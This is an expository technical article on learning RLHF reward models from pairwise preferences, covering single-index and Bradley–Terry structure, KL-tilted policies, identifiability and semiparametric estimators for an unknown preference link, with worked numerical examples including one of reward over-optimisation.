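# Learning a reward model's feature direction from preference data: single-index structure and its consequences for policy optimisation

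## Reward models, optimised policies and single-index models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response to a prompt in a way that predicts human preference. Developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. At this stage, developers call the language model a policy, which is a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt.

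A reward model maps an input with thousands of coordinates to one number. In a single-index model, the output depends on the input only through its projection onto one fixed direction. If a reward has this form, we can calculate how much data it takes to find the direction, and how much reward an optimised policy loses when the estimated direction, or the estimated reward along it, is slightly wrong.

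### Training on pairs

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers attach a small linear layer to a language model's final hidden state, the vector of internal activations at the last token. The layer maps that vector to a single number r(x), where x is a prompt together with one response. Each training example holds one prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person preferred. Comparisons are easier to collect than scores because, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, a rater may be confident that one answer is better than another without knowing whether it deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

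The Bradley–Terry model connects the scores to the choices. It makes the probability that a person prefers x₁ to x₂

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = exp(r(x₁)) / (exp(r(x₁)) + exp(r(x₂))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x₁) − r(x₂)))).

Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

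Suppose the network gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the choice is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Gradient descent pushes the gap upwards, and the magnitude of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability. This is 0.31 when the network ranks the pair correctly and 0.69 when the scores are swapped. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the gap. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero of the reward scale, which may differ for every prompt.

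### From a reward to a policy

With the reward model fixed, developers look for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before optimisation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The temperature β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

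The best policy has an exact formula, and the proof takes two lines. Fix a prompt, and let Z be the sum of π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all responses. Then

E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β E_π[log(π(x) / (π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)))]

= β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β), where π_β(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π_β. This tilted policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over temperature, then normalised. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an added constant, which does not affect the policy because it cancels in the normalisation.

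To see what β does, compare two responses to one prompt:

π_β(x₁)/π_β(x₂) = (π_ref(x₁)/π_ref(x₂)) × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β).

A one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1, by 55 at β = 0.25 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. When β is very large, the policy barely moves from the reference policy. As β falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce. For real language models, developers approximate π_β with reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) rather than computing it by listing every response. Theoretical work usually takes the exact formula as the outcome of training.

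### One direction, two links

Nothing so far restricts the shape of r. A single-index model restricts it severely. Represent the prompt and response as a vector x of d numbers, and suppose that

r(x) = σ*(θ*·x),

where θ* is a vector of length one, the feature direction, and σ* is a function of one variable, the reward link. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, assume exactly this form. It belongs to a wider family that Bruna and Hsu (2025) review in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*. In a multi-index model the average outcome depends on a handful of projections of the input, and one projection is the special case. Statisticians have studied such models since the 1960s, and machine-learning theorists have taken them up more recently as a test bed for how networks discover useful features.

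Suppose the reward in two dimensions is σ*(u) = 2u − u², where u is a point's projection onto θ* = (0.6, 0.8). The reward rises to a maximum of 1 at u = 1 and then falls. The points (1, 0.5), (−1, 2) and (5, −2.5) are far apart, but each has projection 1 and so earns the maximum reward. The contours of equal reward are parallel lines perpendicular to θ*. The reward is 0 on the lines at projections 0 and 2, and highest on the line midway between them. Moving any distance along a contour, in the direction (0.8, −0.6), leaves the reward unchanged. In d dimensions, the contours are hyperplanes, and the reward is constant along d − 1 independent directions.

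The remaining unknowns are a direction, which takes d − 1 numbers to specify, and one curve. By convention, θ* has length one, because doubling the vector and stretching the curve to match gives the same reward.

"Link" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to mix up. The reward link σ* turns the projection of one response into that response's reward. The preference link, written Φ, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person picks one response over the other. Putting both into one formula gives

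P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = Φ(σ*(θ*·x₁) − σ*(θ*·x₂)).

Φ climbs from 0 to 1 and never turns back. σ* can rise and fall, as in the example. The Bradley–Terry model fixes Φ as the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and leaves σ* open. (Many papers write the logistic function as σ, which does not help.)

The usual justification for Φ is that a person judges each response by its reward plus random noise and picks the one with the larger total. Φ is then the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two noise terms. Gumbel noise gives the logistic function, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, and normally distributed noise gives the probit link. The choice of link affects the inferred reward gaps. If people prefer one response 69% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another, the reward gap in the 99% pair is 5.7 times as large under the logistic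 link, but 4.7 times as large under the probit link.

A curved reward link complicates pairwise data because the probability above then depends on two projections, one for each response. If σ* is a straight line, the probability depends only on the projection of x₁ − x₂. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) also obtains a single index for pairs, but its index is a reward difference implied by the policy and need not be a linear projection.

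### Where the reward has to be right

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs that it puts in the same order as the true reward. Held-out comparisons give an estimate of accuracy, but the estimate depends on which pairs they contain. Pairs drawn from the reference policy are the wrong test, because the tilted policy moves away from the reference policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

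Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy produces A 70% of the time, B 29.9% and C 0.1%. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 4. On the reference policy's responses, this reward model looks excellent, with a mean squared error of 0.016 and the correct ordering for 99.5% of the pairs in which the two responses differ. The tilted policy built from its scores behaves as follows.

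| Temperature β | A | B | C | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 45.7% | 53.0% | 1.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 21.1% | 66.7% | 12.2% | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 9.1% | 90.5% | 3.81 | 0.19 |

Moderate optimisation helps because the reward model correctly ranks B above A. By β = 0.25, however, the policy mostly produces C, the worst response. The learned reward is then at its highest in the table and the true reward at its lowest, which is known as over-optimisation. C overtakes B when β falls to the gap between their learned rewards divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities, which is 2/log 299, or 0.35. Making C rarer does surprisingly little to prevent this. If C were a thousand times rarer, at one response in a million, it would still overtake B at β = 0.16.

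The same thing happens along the feature direction of a single-index model. Let the inputs under the reference policy follow a standard normal distribution, as Higuchi and colleagues assume, and for simplicity let the reward equal the projection u. Multiplying the normal density exp(−u²/2) by exp(u/β) gives another normal density with its centre moved from 0 to 1/β. The distribution in every perpendicular direction stays the same. At β = 0.25 the centre is at 4, a value that the reference policy exceeds about three times in 100,000 draws, so a sample of ordinary size from the reference policy contains almost no information about the reward there. Theorists study this as a problem of coverage, meaning how well the training distribution represents the inputs that the optimised policy produces. If the learned direction is 30 degrees off, the centre still moves by 4, but only 3.5 of that is along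 θ*, and the policy also moves by 2 in a direction that does not affect the reward.

More data of the same kind may not improve the policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are linear in d known features. They proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate from n comparisons converges at a rate of about √(d/n) when error is measured only along directions in which the compared responses differ. They also constructed cases in which the policy that always picks the top-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large n is. They address this with pessimism, marking down responses that the data represent poorly. The policy's shortfall then also shrinks at about √(d/n), given adequate coverage.

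Experiments on language models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compared benchmark scores with the quality of the policies that PPO produced. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good policies. Policies performed markedly worse when the reward model and policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts, often even when the reward model had a top benchmark score. Distribution shift is probably not the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

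Theory began with the easier case of fixed, known features. Zhu and colleagues take the features from a pre-trained model with its last layer removed, so the reward link is linear and finding the direction is logistic regression. In 2026 *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* still called this assumption standard. Two papers drop different parts of this setup. Kallus, in December 2025, kept the pairwise comparisons and asked how to learn a good policy when the preference link is unknown. Higuchi and colleagues, in May 2026, replaced the comparisons with noisy numerical scores, which removes the preference link, and asked how a neural network finds θ* when the reward link is nonlinear and what the tilted policy then loses. Neither set of theorems implies the other.

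## When preference data have a single-index form

Even if the reward of one response depends on a single projection, the choice between two responses may not. Whether the choice has a single-index form depends on the shape of the reward link and on the definition of an index, which can mean a projection of the input or, more loosely, any single number computed from it.

### Linear rewards

Suppose the reward is linear in a fixed list of features φ(x), such as the coordinates of a language model's final hidden state. Then r(x) = θ·φ(x), and

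P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = Φ(θ·φ(x₁) − θ·φ(x₂)) = Φ(θ·(φ(x₁) − φ(x₂))).

A pair of responses affects the choice only through the projection of their feature difference onto θ, so the model is single-index for any preference link Φ. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel in the difference, so comparisons contain no information about their weights.

The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, for any direction in which the compared responses rarely differ. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure it with a quantity they call connectivity. For a linear reward, the mean squared difference between paired responses along a direction in feature space can be computed for both the training pairs and the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the training value to the test value over all directions. Their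 bound on the error of the learned reward gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity.

They then trained linear reward models on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested them on pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises safety, gave 74.0% accuracy, and training on SHP gave 78.4%. HH-RLHF produced larger reward gaps than SHP, which should make ranking easier, but its connectivity was lower, at 0.0003 compared with 0.0015 for SHP. UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%, with a connectivity of 0.0009 and the largest reward gaps. Reward gaps and connectivity both seem to matter, though four datasets are too few to separate their effects.

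### A curved reward link

Now let r(x) = σ*(θ*·x), where σ* is not a straight line. If the two responses have projections u₁ and u₂ onto θ*, the probability that the first is chosen is Φ(σ*(u₁) − σ*(u₂)).

In the earlier example, σ*(u) = 2u − u², the rewards at projections 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response at projection 1 beats one at projection 0 with probability 73%, while a response at projection 2 beats one at projection 1 with probability 27%. The first projection exceeds the second by 1 in both pairs, so the projection of x₁ − x₂ does not determine the choice probability. The reward gap is (u₁ − u₂)(2 − u₁ − u₂), which depends on the sum of the projections as well as their difference.

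No other single projection of the 2d-dimensional vector (x₁, x₂) determines the reward gap either. If the gap were F(au₁ + bu₂) for some function F, differentiating with respect to u₁ and u₂ would give σ*′(u₁) = aF′ and −σ*′(u₂) = bF′. The ratio σ*′(u₁)/σ*′(u₂) would then be the same for every u₁ and u₂, which happens only when σ* is a straight line.

A curved reward link therefore produces a two-index model, with directions (θ*, 0) and (0, θ*) in the joint input. Both directions use the same θ*, so there are still only d − 1 numbers to learn, but the extra index affects how many comparisons a network needs to learn them. Higuchi and colleagues use numerical scores that each rate one response, so this complication does not arise in their setting.

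### An index built from a policy

The choice depends on the pair only through the reward gap σ*(u₁) − σ*(u₂), which is a single number. In the looser sense of "index", any reward combined with any common preference link therefore gives a single-index model. This is not much use on its own, because the reward is unknown. Kallus makes it useful by writing the reward gap in terms of the policy to be learned.

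Kallus starts from a budget where the previous section had a penalty. The best policy π* maximises average reward among all policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most κ. Kallus's Theorem 1 gives its form: if the budget binds, π* is the tilted policy at whichever temperature β* uses up the budget exactly. The budget binds when it is too small to pay for putting all the probability on the highest-reward responses. If the best response to every prompt has a reference probability of 30%, that would cost log(1/0.3) = 1.2, so any κ below 1.2 binds. (The theorem also covers other divergences, with another function in place of the logarithm below.)

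The single-index form follows in three steps. Start from the tilted-policy formula, π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β*)/Z, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x) = β* log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β* log Z.

Z is a sum over all responses to the prompt, so it is the same for x₁ and x₂ and cancels when we subtract:

r(x₁) − r(x₂) = β* t*(x₁, x₂), where t*(x₁, x₂) = log(π*(x₁)/π_ref(x₁)) − log(π*(x₂)/π_ref(x₂)).

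Finally, put this gap into the preference link:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = Φ(β* t*(x₁, x₂)) = Ψ*(t*(x₁, x₂)), where Ψ*(u) = Φ(β*u).

Since Φ is unknown anyway, we can treat Ψ* as the unknown link and never estimate β* separately. It follows from Kallus's Proposition 1 that if the policy class contains π*, then some policy in the class, together with some increasing link, reproduces the choice probabilities exactly.

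For example, suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 10%, and π* gives them 30% and 5%. The index is log 3 − log 0.5 = 1.79. With β* = 0.5 and a logistic Φ, the reward gap is 0.90 and people pick the first response 71% of the time. Raising β* to 1 raises the reward gap to 1.79, but if the link is also half as steep, people still pick the first response 71% of the time.

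Direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.) makes the same substitution to train a policy without a separate reward model. It assumes a logistic link, which can distort the policy if the true link is different. Kallus leaves the link unspecified, which requires different estimators.

The index t* in Kallus's single-index framework can be any function that the policy class can express, not just a projection onto one direction in input space. For a language model, t* is a difference between log-probability ratios that transformers compute over whole responses, and there may be no direction θ* to find. Kallus's result therefore does not support the assumption that a reward depends on one projection, although such a reward fits the framework if the policy class contains the policy it induces.

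If π* lies outside the class, people's choices still depend only on t*, but no policy in the class has t* as its index. Each estimator then yields its own best approximation. Kallus notes that this approximation may fit the preferences well and still give a worse policy. The paper's guarantees do not cover this case.

### What comparisons can identify

As the previous section explained, comparisons cannot identify a constant added to all the rewards for one prompt, but that constant cancels in the tilted policy. When the link is unknown, they cannot identify the scale of the rewards either, because doubling every reward and stretching the link to match leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning method, handles an unknown link by using only the signs of reward differences, on the grounds that recovering the full reward is difficult if not impossible.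 Kallus keeps more information, because the aim is to learn a policy, and that does not require the missing constants.

The reward scale also cancels when the budget κ is fixed, because κ determines the temperature, and multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same factor leaves the tilted policy unchanged. With a fixed penalty β, the scale does affect the policy. At β = 0.5, a one-point reward advantage multiplies the odds by 7.4, and doubling the rewards raises that factor to 55.

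Kallus's Theorem 2 extends this from exact to approximate recovery. For a candidate policy π, let h(x) = log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), and let h* be the same quantity for π*. Let ρ(h) be the root-mean-square distance between h and h*, averaged over the reference policy's responses and minimised over a separate shift for each prompt and one positive scale shared by all prompts. Once the candidate's temperature is adjusted to meet the budget, its average distance from π* is at most Cρ(h) for a constant C.

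In the proof, C grows with the largest factor by which the policies raise the probability of any response. In the three-response example of the previous section, optimisation at β = 0.25 raised the probability of the worst response from 0.1% to 90.5%, a factor of 905. When C is that large, a policy can be bad even if the average error under the reference policy is small.

If an index t fits the choices, then m(t) fits them equally well for any strictly increasing function m, because the unknown link can undo m. Finding the policy requires knowing the index up to scale, which the choices alone do not determine. Kallus therefore assumes an identification condition: if t* = m(t) on the compared pairs for some non-decreasing m, then h* equals ah plus a prompt-dependent constant, with a ≥ 0.

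Three responses show why this condition is often reasonable. Reward gaps add up, so the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose those two smaller gaps are both 1, making the large one 2. Cubing the index turns them into 1, 1 and 8, and no set of rewards has those gaps. For a reshaped index to remain a difference of scores, m must satisfy

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

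This is Cauchy's functional equation, whose only non-decreasing solutions have the form m(u) = au. With two responses per prompt there is just one pair to compare, so the argument shows only that m(−u) = −m(u).

Three responses to one prompt are not enough for identification. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 have gaps of 2, 1 and 3, while rewards of 2.5, 1 and 0 have gaps of 1.5, 1 and 2.5. The gaps are in the same order of size, so both sets of rewards can fit the same choices with different links. Other prompts must supply the gaps in between. Kallus's Theorem 3 requires that, for every index in the class, every gap u in its range and every sufficiently small gap v, some prompt has three responses with successive gaps u and v. The sampling process must be able to produce all three pairs of these responses, although a real dataset may still contain just one pair per prompt. Under these conditions,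 Cauchy's equation holds across the whole range, and the identification condition follows.

### When one index is not enough

Everything above assumes one reward and one preference link for all comparisons, but people may judge some prompts much less reliably than others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, model this by dividing the reward gap by a noise scale q that depends on the prompt. Binary choices then identify only the ratio of the reward gap to q.

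Suppose the better response has a true reward one point higher on each of two prompts, with q = 0.5 on the first and q = 2 on the second. People choose it 88% of the time on the first prompt and 62% on the second. A Bradley–Terry model fits both figures exactly, with reward gaps of 2 and 0.5. At β = 0.5, the resulting policy multiplies the odds of the better response by 55 on the first prompt and 2.7 on the second, whereas optimising the true reward would multiply them by 7.4 on both. A KL budget cannot correct this, because it sets one scale for all prompts.

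Khorasani and colleagues also use ratings of how strongly people prefer one response, which they convert into margins in reward units. They proved that, within their model, known margins can identify a prompt's noise scale, but never from a single comparison. Most prompts in their training data have only one pair, so they estimate the scale by pooling prompts with similar features. They do not claim that this estimate equals the true noise.

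Noise may also depend on the responses themselves. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a probit model that divides the reward gap by √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the noise levels of the two responses, so in general the preference probability is not a function of any one reward gap. Kallus considers a weaker assumption that allows such noise: the noise has median zero for every pair. The data then determine only which response has the higher reward. That can be enough to find a linear index up to scale, but not a flexible one, since many differently shaped functions give reward gaps with the same signs.

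Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which attention varies between pairs. The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People pay little attention except when comparing B with C, so they choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% of the time and B over C 62% of the time. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but with equal numbers of each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, with scores of about 0.33 for B, 0.27 for A and 0 for C. Changing the preference link does not help, because A beats B and C equally often. Any strictly increasing link shared by all pairs therefore implies that B and C have equal rewards, in which case people would choose B over C 50% of the time, not 62%.

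Xing proves that a Bradley–Terry reward exists exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, Xing found departures from this rule larger than sampling noise. The test assumes a logistic link. If responses A, B and C had rewards 2, 1 and 0 and people's choices followed a probit link, the log odds would be 1.67 for A over B, 1.67 for B over C and 3.76 for A over C. The first two sum to 3.34 instead of 3.76, so the data would violate the rule even though one index explains every choice. Some of the departures in the Arena votes could therefore come from assuming the wrong link.

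Preference data can keep the single-index form even when annotators differ. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) models workers who share one reward but follow it with different reliability, so each worker has their own multiplier on the reward gap. If pairs are assigned to workers at random, the average choice probability still depends only on the reward gap, but through a different link. Suppose half the workers have a multiplier of 4 and half 0.2. On average, they choose the better response 77% of the time when the gap is 1 and 82% when it is 3. A logistic link would make the second gap look only 1.3 times as large as the first, though it is three times as large. Kallus's approach can accommodate this because it treats the link as unknown, which is a practical argument for using it.

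Annotators with different rewards are a harder problem. If three equally large groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that a single person can also have intransitive preferences when different qualities of a response dominate different comparisons.

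The obvious remedy is to model the groups separately, but pairwise data may not reveal them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that such data cannot in general identify the distribution of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. Pairwise data can be enough under stronger assumptions. For example, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes a result that almost all parameter values of a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models are identifiable if there are at least five items and every pair of them is compared.

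The single-index form can also hold when the fitted number is not a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies people's comparisons between short segments of behaviour. If people judge a segment by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, rather than by the reward it collects, the model learns the optimal advantage, which measures that shortfall. Two segments can each earn −2 though only one follows an optimal route. The distinction disappears for complete attempts from the same starting point with predictable outcomes, so it matters more for multi-turn conversations than for single answers.

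### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

Developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model without checking whether any reward of that form fits. Pukdee and colleagues work out what they get. They begin with a sufficient condition for a good fit. If, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset are statistically independent of each other, a Bradley–Terry reward fits exactly, and it equals

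r(x) = log(p₊(x)/p₋(x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of x appearing as the chosen and as the rejected response. Conversely, for any preferences that fit the model, one can construct a dataset with this independence and the same choice probabilities. The condition gives developers something to check. If someone wrote each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are strongly dependent and the model may well be wrong.

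When no Bradley–Terry reward fits people's choice probabilities, training still has a well-defined target. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, up to a constant and a fixed multiplier, the expected loss equals the average KL divergence between those probabilities and the model's predictions, weighted by how often each pair appears. With unlimited data, training finds the reward that minimises this divergence. More data brings the fitted model closer to that reward, but doesn't remove the mismatch between the reward's predictions and people's actual choice probabilities.

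They checked this on synthetic preferences over 16 items, first with choices that followed a Bradley–Terry model and then with added cycles that no such model can represent. They designed the cycles to leave the best-fitting reward unchanged. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached the same target in both versions. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points without cycles but only to 6.6 with them.

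In general, the target itself depends on the choice of pairs. Across the three groups of annotators described earlier, two-to-one majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If half the comparisons are between A and B and each of the other two pairs makes up a quarter, the best-fitting scores are 0.27 for A, 0.13 for C and 0 for B. The model then ranks A above C and C above B, although two thirds of annotators disagree with each of those rankings.

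## Estimating the index when the choice rule is unknown

Standard logistic training can find the right reward direction even when the true preference link is not logistic. This holds for any increasing link if a single index determines every choice, the reward is linear in fixed features, and those features are roughly normal. This is not assured for flexible policies, for which Kallus adapts three estimators from econometrics that learn the index without assuming a particular link.

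### Why a wrong link can be harmless

Take a reward that is linear in fixed features, and write D for the feature difference φ(x₁) − φ(x₂). Let z be 1 if a person picks x₁ and 0 if they pick x₂, so that z equals 1 with probability Φ(θ·D). Suppose D follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Stein's lemma, which is integration by parts applied to the normal density, gives

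E[zD] = E[Φ(θ·D) D] = Σθ × E[Φ′(θ·D)].

The last factor is a positive number because the link Φ is increasing. So multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ gives θ times a positive number, and the link affects only that number. If θ has length one and Σ is the identity matrix, the number is 0.21 for the logistic link and 0.40 for a person who always picks the better response.

This holds because D is the sum of a part proportional to the index θ·D and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Uncorrelated jointly normal variables are independent, so the remainder is independent of the choice and averages to zero in E[zD], whatever the link function.

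Ordinary linear regression of z on D estimates this quantity, the inverse of Σ times E[zD]. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) traces the estimator to Brillinger (1983) and proves that, for an increasing link, its error typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. According to *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (2016), the method works with normal features whenever the average outcome is correlated with the index. An increasing preference link always meets this condition, but a reward link may not. For example, if people gave numerical scores and σ*(u) were u², the correlation would be zero and the linear estimate would approach zero as n grew.

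Reward modelling uses logistic regression instead. Li and Duan's *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989) showed that, under suitable conditions, any regression of the maximum-likelihood type recovers the direction up to a multiplier, even with the wrong link. This result did not rule out a multiplier of zero, which would erase the direction, or a negative one, which would reverse every ranking. Chang, Park and Yan's *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (2025) proved that the multiplier is positive for binary choices. The main condition is that the average of D, given the index, is linear in the index, which holds for every elliptical distribution, including the normal. The multiplier's size remains unknown, but the scale of the reward cancels under a fixed KL budget.

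Without that condition, the fitted direction can be badly wrong. Suppose responses have two features, the true reward weights are θ = (3, 1), and the two responses in every training pair differ by one unit in exactly one feature. The annotators are the mixed group from the previous section, who choose the better response 82% of the time when the reward gap is 3 and 77% of the time when it is 1. Logistic regression fits both percentages exactly by setting the weights to the log odds, 1.54 and 1.19, which puts the direction 19 degrees off. A response that is one unit better on the first feature and two units worse on the second then has a true reward that is higher by 1 but a fitted reward that is lower by 0.84. More pairs of the same kind would not correct this. If the same annotators judged pairs with normally distributed feature differences, logistic regression would recover the right direction.

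Sometimes no estimator can recover the direction. In *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements*, Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012) give an example with noise-free choices and features that are all +1 or −1. The weights (1, ½, 0, …, 0) and (1, −½, 0, …, 0) produce identical choices, because the first feature always determines the sign of the weighted sum. They also prove that, for independent features and a smooth link, the squared error that remains with unlimited data is at most proportional to the direction's largest coordinate, so it is small when no single coordinate dominates.

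Hall and Li's *On almost Linearity of Low Dimensional Projections from High Dimensional Data* offers similar reassurance, concluding that in high dimension the linearity condition nearly holds for most directions. But the direction underlying human preferences is not random, and a language model's features are not independent, so neither result guarantees that a wrong link is harmless in practice. Both results also require the index to be linear in the features. When DPO trains a whole language model, the index is a nonlinear function of the responses, so the averaging argument no longer applies.

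### Estimators that leave the link open

Economists have studied choice models with an unknown link since the 1970s, mostly with a linear index θ·D. Manski's maximum score estimator (1975) picks the θ for which the sign of θ·D predicts the most choices correctly. It needs only the weaker noise assumption from the previous section, that the noise has median zero for every pair.

The maximum score estimator, which picks the direction that predicts the most choices correctly, converges slowly. Its error shrinks like n^(−1/3), a rate that Kim and Pollard derived for a whole family of estimators in *Cube Root Asymptotics*. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual 1/√n rate. A rough calculation explains the exponent. A candidate direction at a small angle ε from the true one makes different predictions only for pairs with an index near zero, which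 are a fraction of about ε of all pairs. People's choices on those pairs are nearly random, so the true direction's expected advantage is only about ε per pair. Over all pairs, its expected lead in the share of correct predictions is therefore about ε², while random variation in that lead is about √(ε/n). The two are equal when ε is about n^(−1/3).

Han's maximum rank correlation estimator (1987) matches each comparison in which the person picked x₁ with each one in which the person picked x₂. If all comparisons share one increasing link, θ·D tends to be larger in the first, and the estimate is the θ for which this holds most often. Sherman (1993) proved in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* that the estimator's error shrinks like 1/√n. Maximum score compares each index only with zero, while rank correlation compares it with every other index, and averaging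 over so many thresholds smooths out the jumps in the count. This gain depends on the shared link, which maximum score does not need.

A third approach is to estimate the link along with θ. Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, maximised the likelihood jointly over θ and all possible distribution functions, and proved that the estimate converges to the truth but did not establish how fast. Groeneboom and Hendrickx (2016), in *Current status linear regression*, reported that the best rate proved for this kind of estimator in a closely related model was n^(−1/3), and that nobody knew whether it achieved 1/√n. They achieved 1/√n with the same monotone link estimates by solving an equation for θ instead of maximising the likelihood.

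Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, use a smooth estimate of the link. For each candidate θ, they average the choices made on pairs with similar values of θ·D and treat the result as the choice probability. Their estimator attains the lowest variance possible without knowing the link, a bound that Han's estimator does not reach. In their simulations, not knowing the link reduced accuracy only slightly.

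### Three ways to train a policy

Kallus extends these methods from linear indices to policies. Let t be the index from the previous section, with the policy in training in place of π*, and write Λ for the logistic function. Up to a scale factor on t, DPO chooses the policy that maximises the average over all pairs of

z log Λ(t) + (1 − z) log(1 − Λ(t)).

Profiled semiparametric preference optimisation (PSPO) follows Cosslett. It replaces Λ with whichever non-decreasing function Ψ makes the choices most probable under the current policy, then looks for the policy with the highest likelihood after that replacement. Training alternates between two steps:

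1. With the policy fixed, sort the pairs by index and fit Ψ by isotonic regression, which pools neighbouring pairs wherever the fitted probabilities would otherwise fall. If the sorted choices are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, ½, ½, 1, 1.
2. With Ψ fixed, take several gradient steps on the policy, then refit Ψ.

Kallus proves that PSPO's policy error goes to zero as the data grow but, like Cosslett, gives no rate. Optimisation is the more immediate difficulty. A step function is flat almost everywhere, so it provides no gradient, and fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 can make the loss infinite. The implementation therefore interpolates between the steps and clips the probabilities, so it no longer maximises exactly the objective in the theorem.

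Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) follows Klein and Spady. For a pair with index u, it estimates the choice probability by kernel regression, which averages the choices on other pairs and gives the most weight to pairs with indices near u. OSPO then uses the DPO objective with this estimate in place of Λ. Errors in the estimated link enter the bound on the policy's error mainly as products of two small terms, so a fairly rough estimate of the link can be enough.

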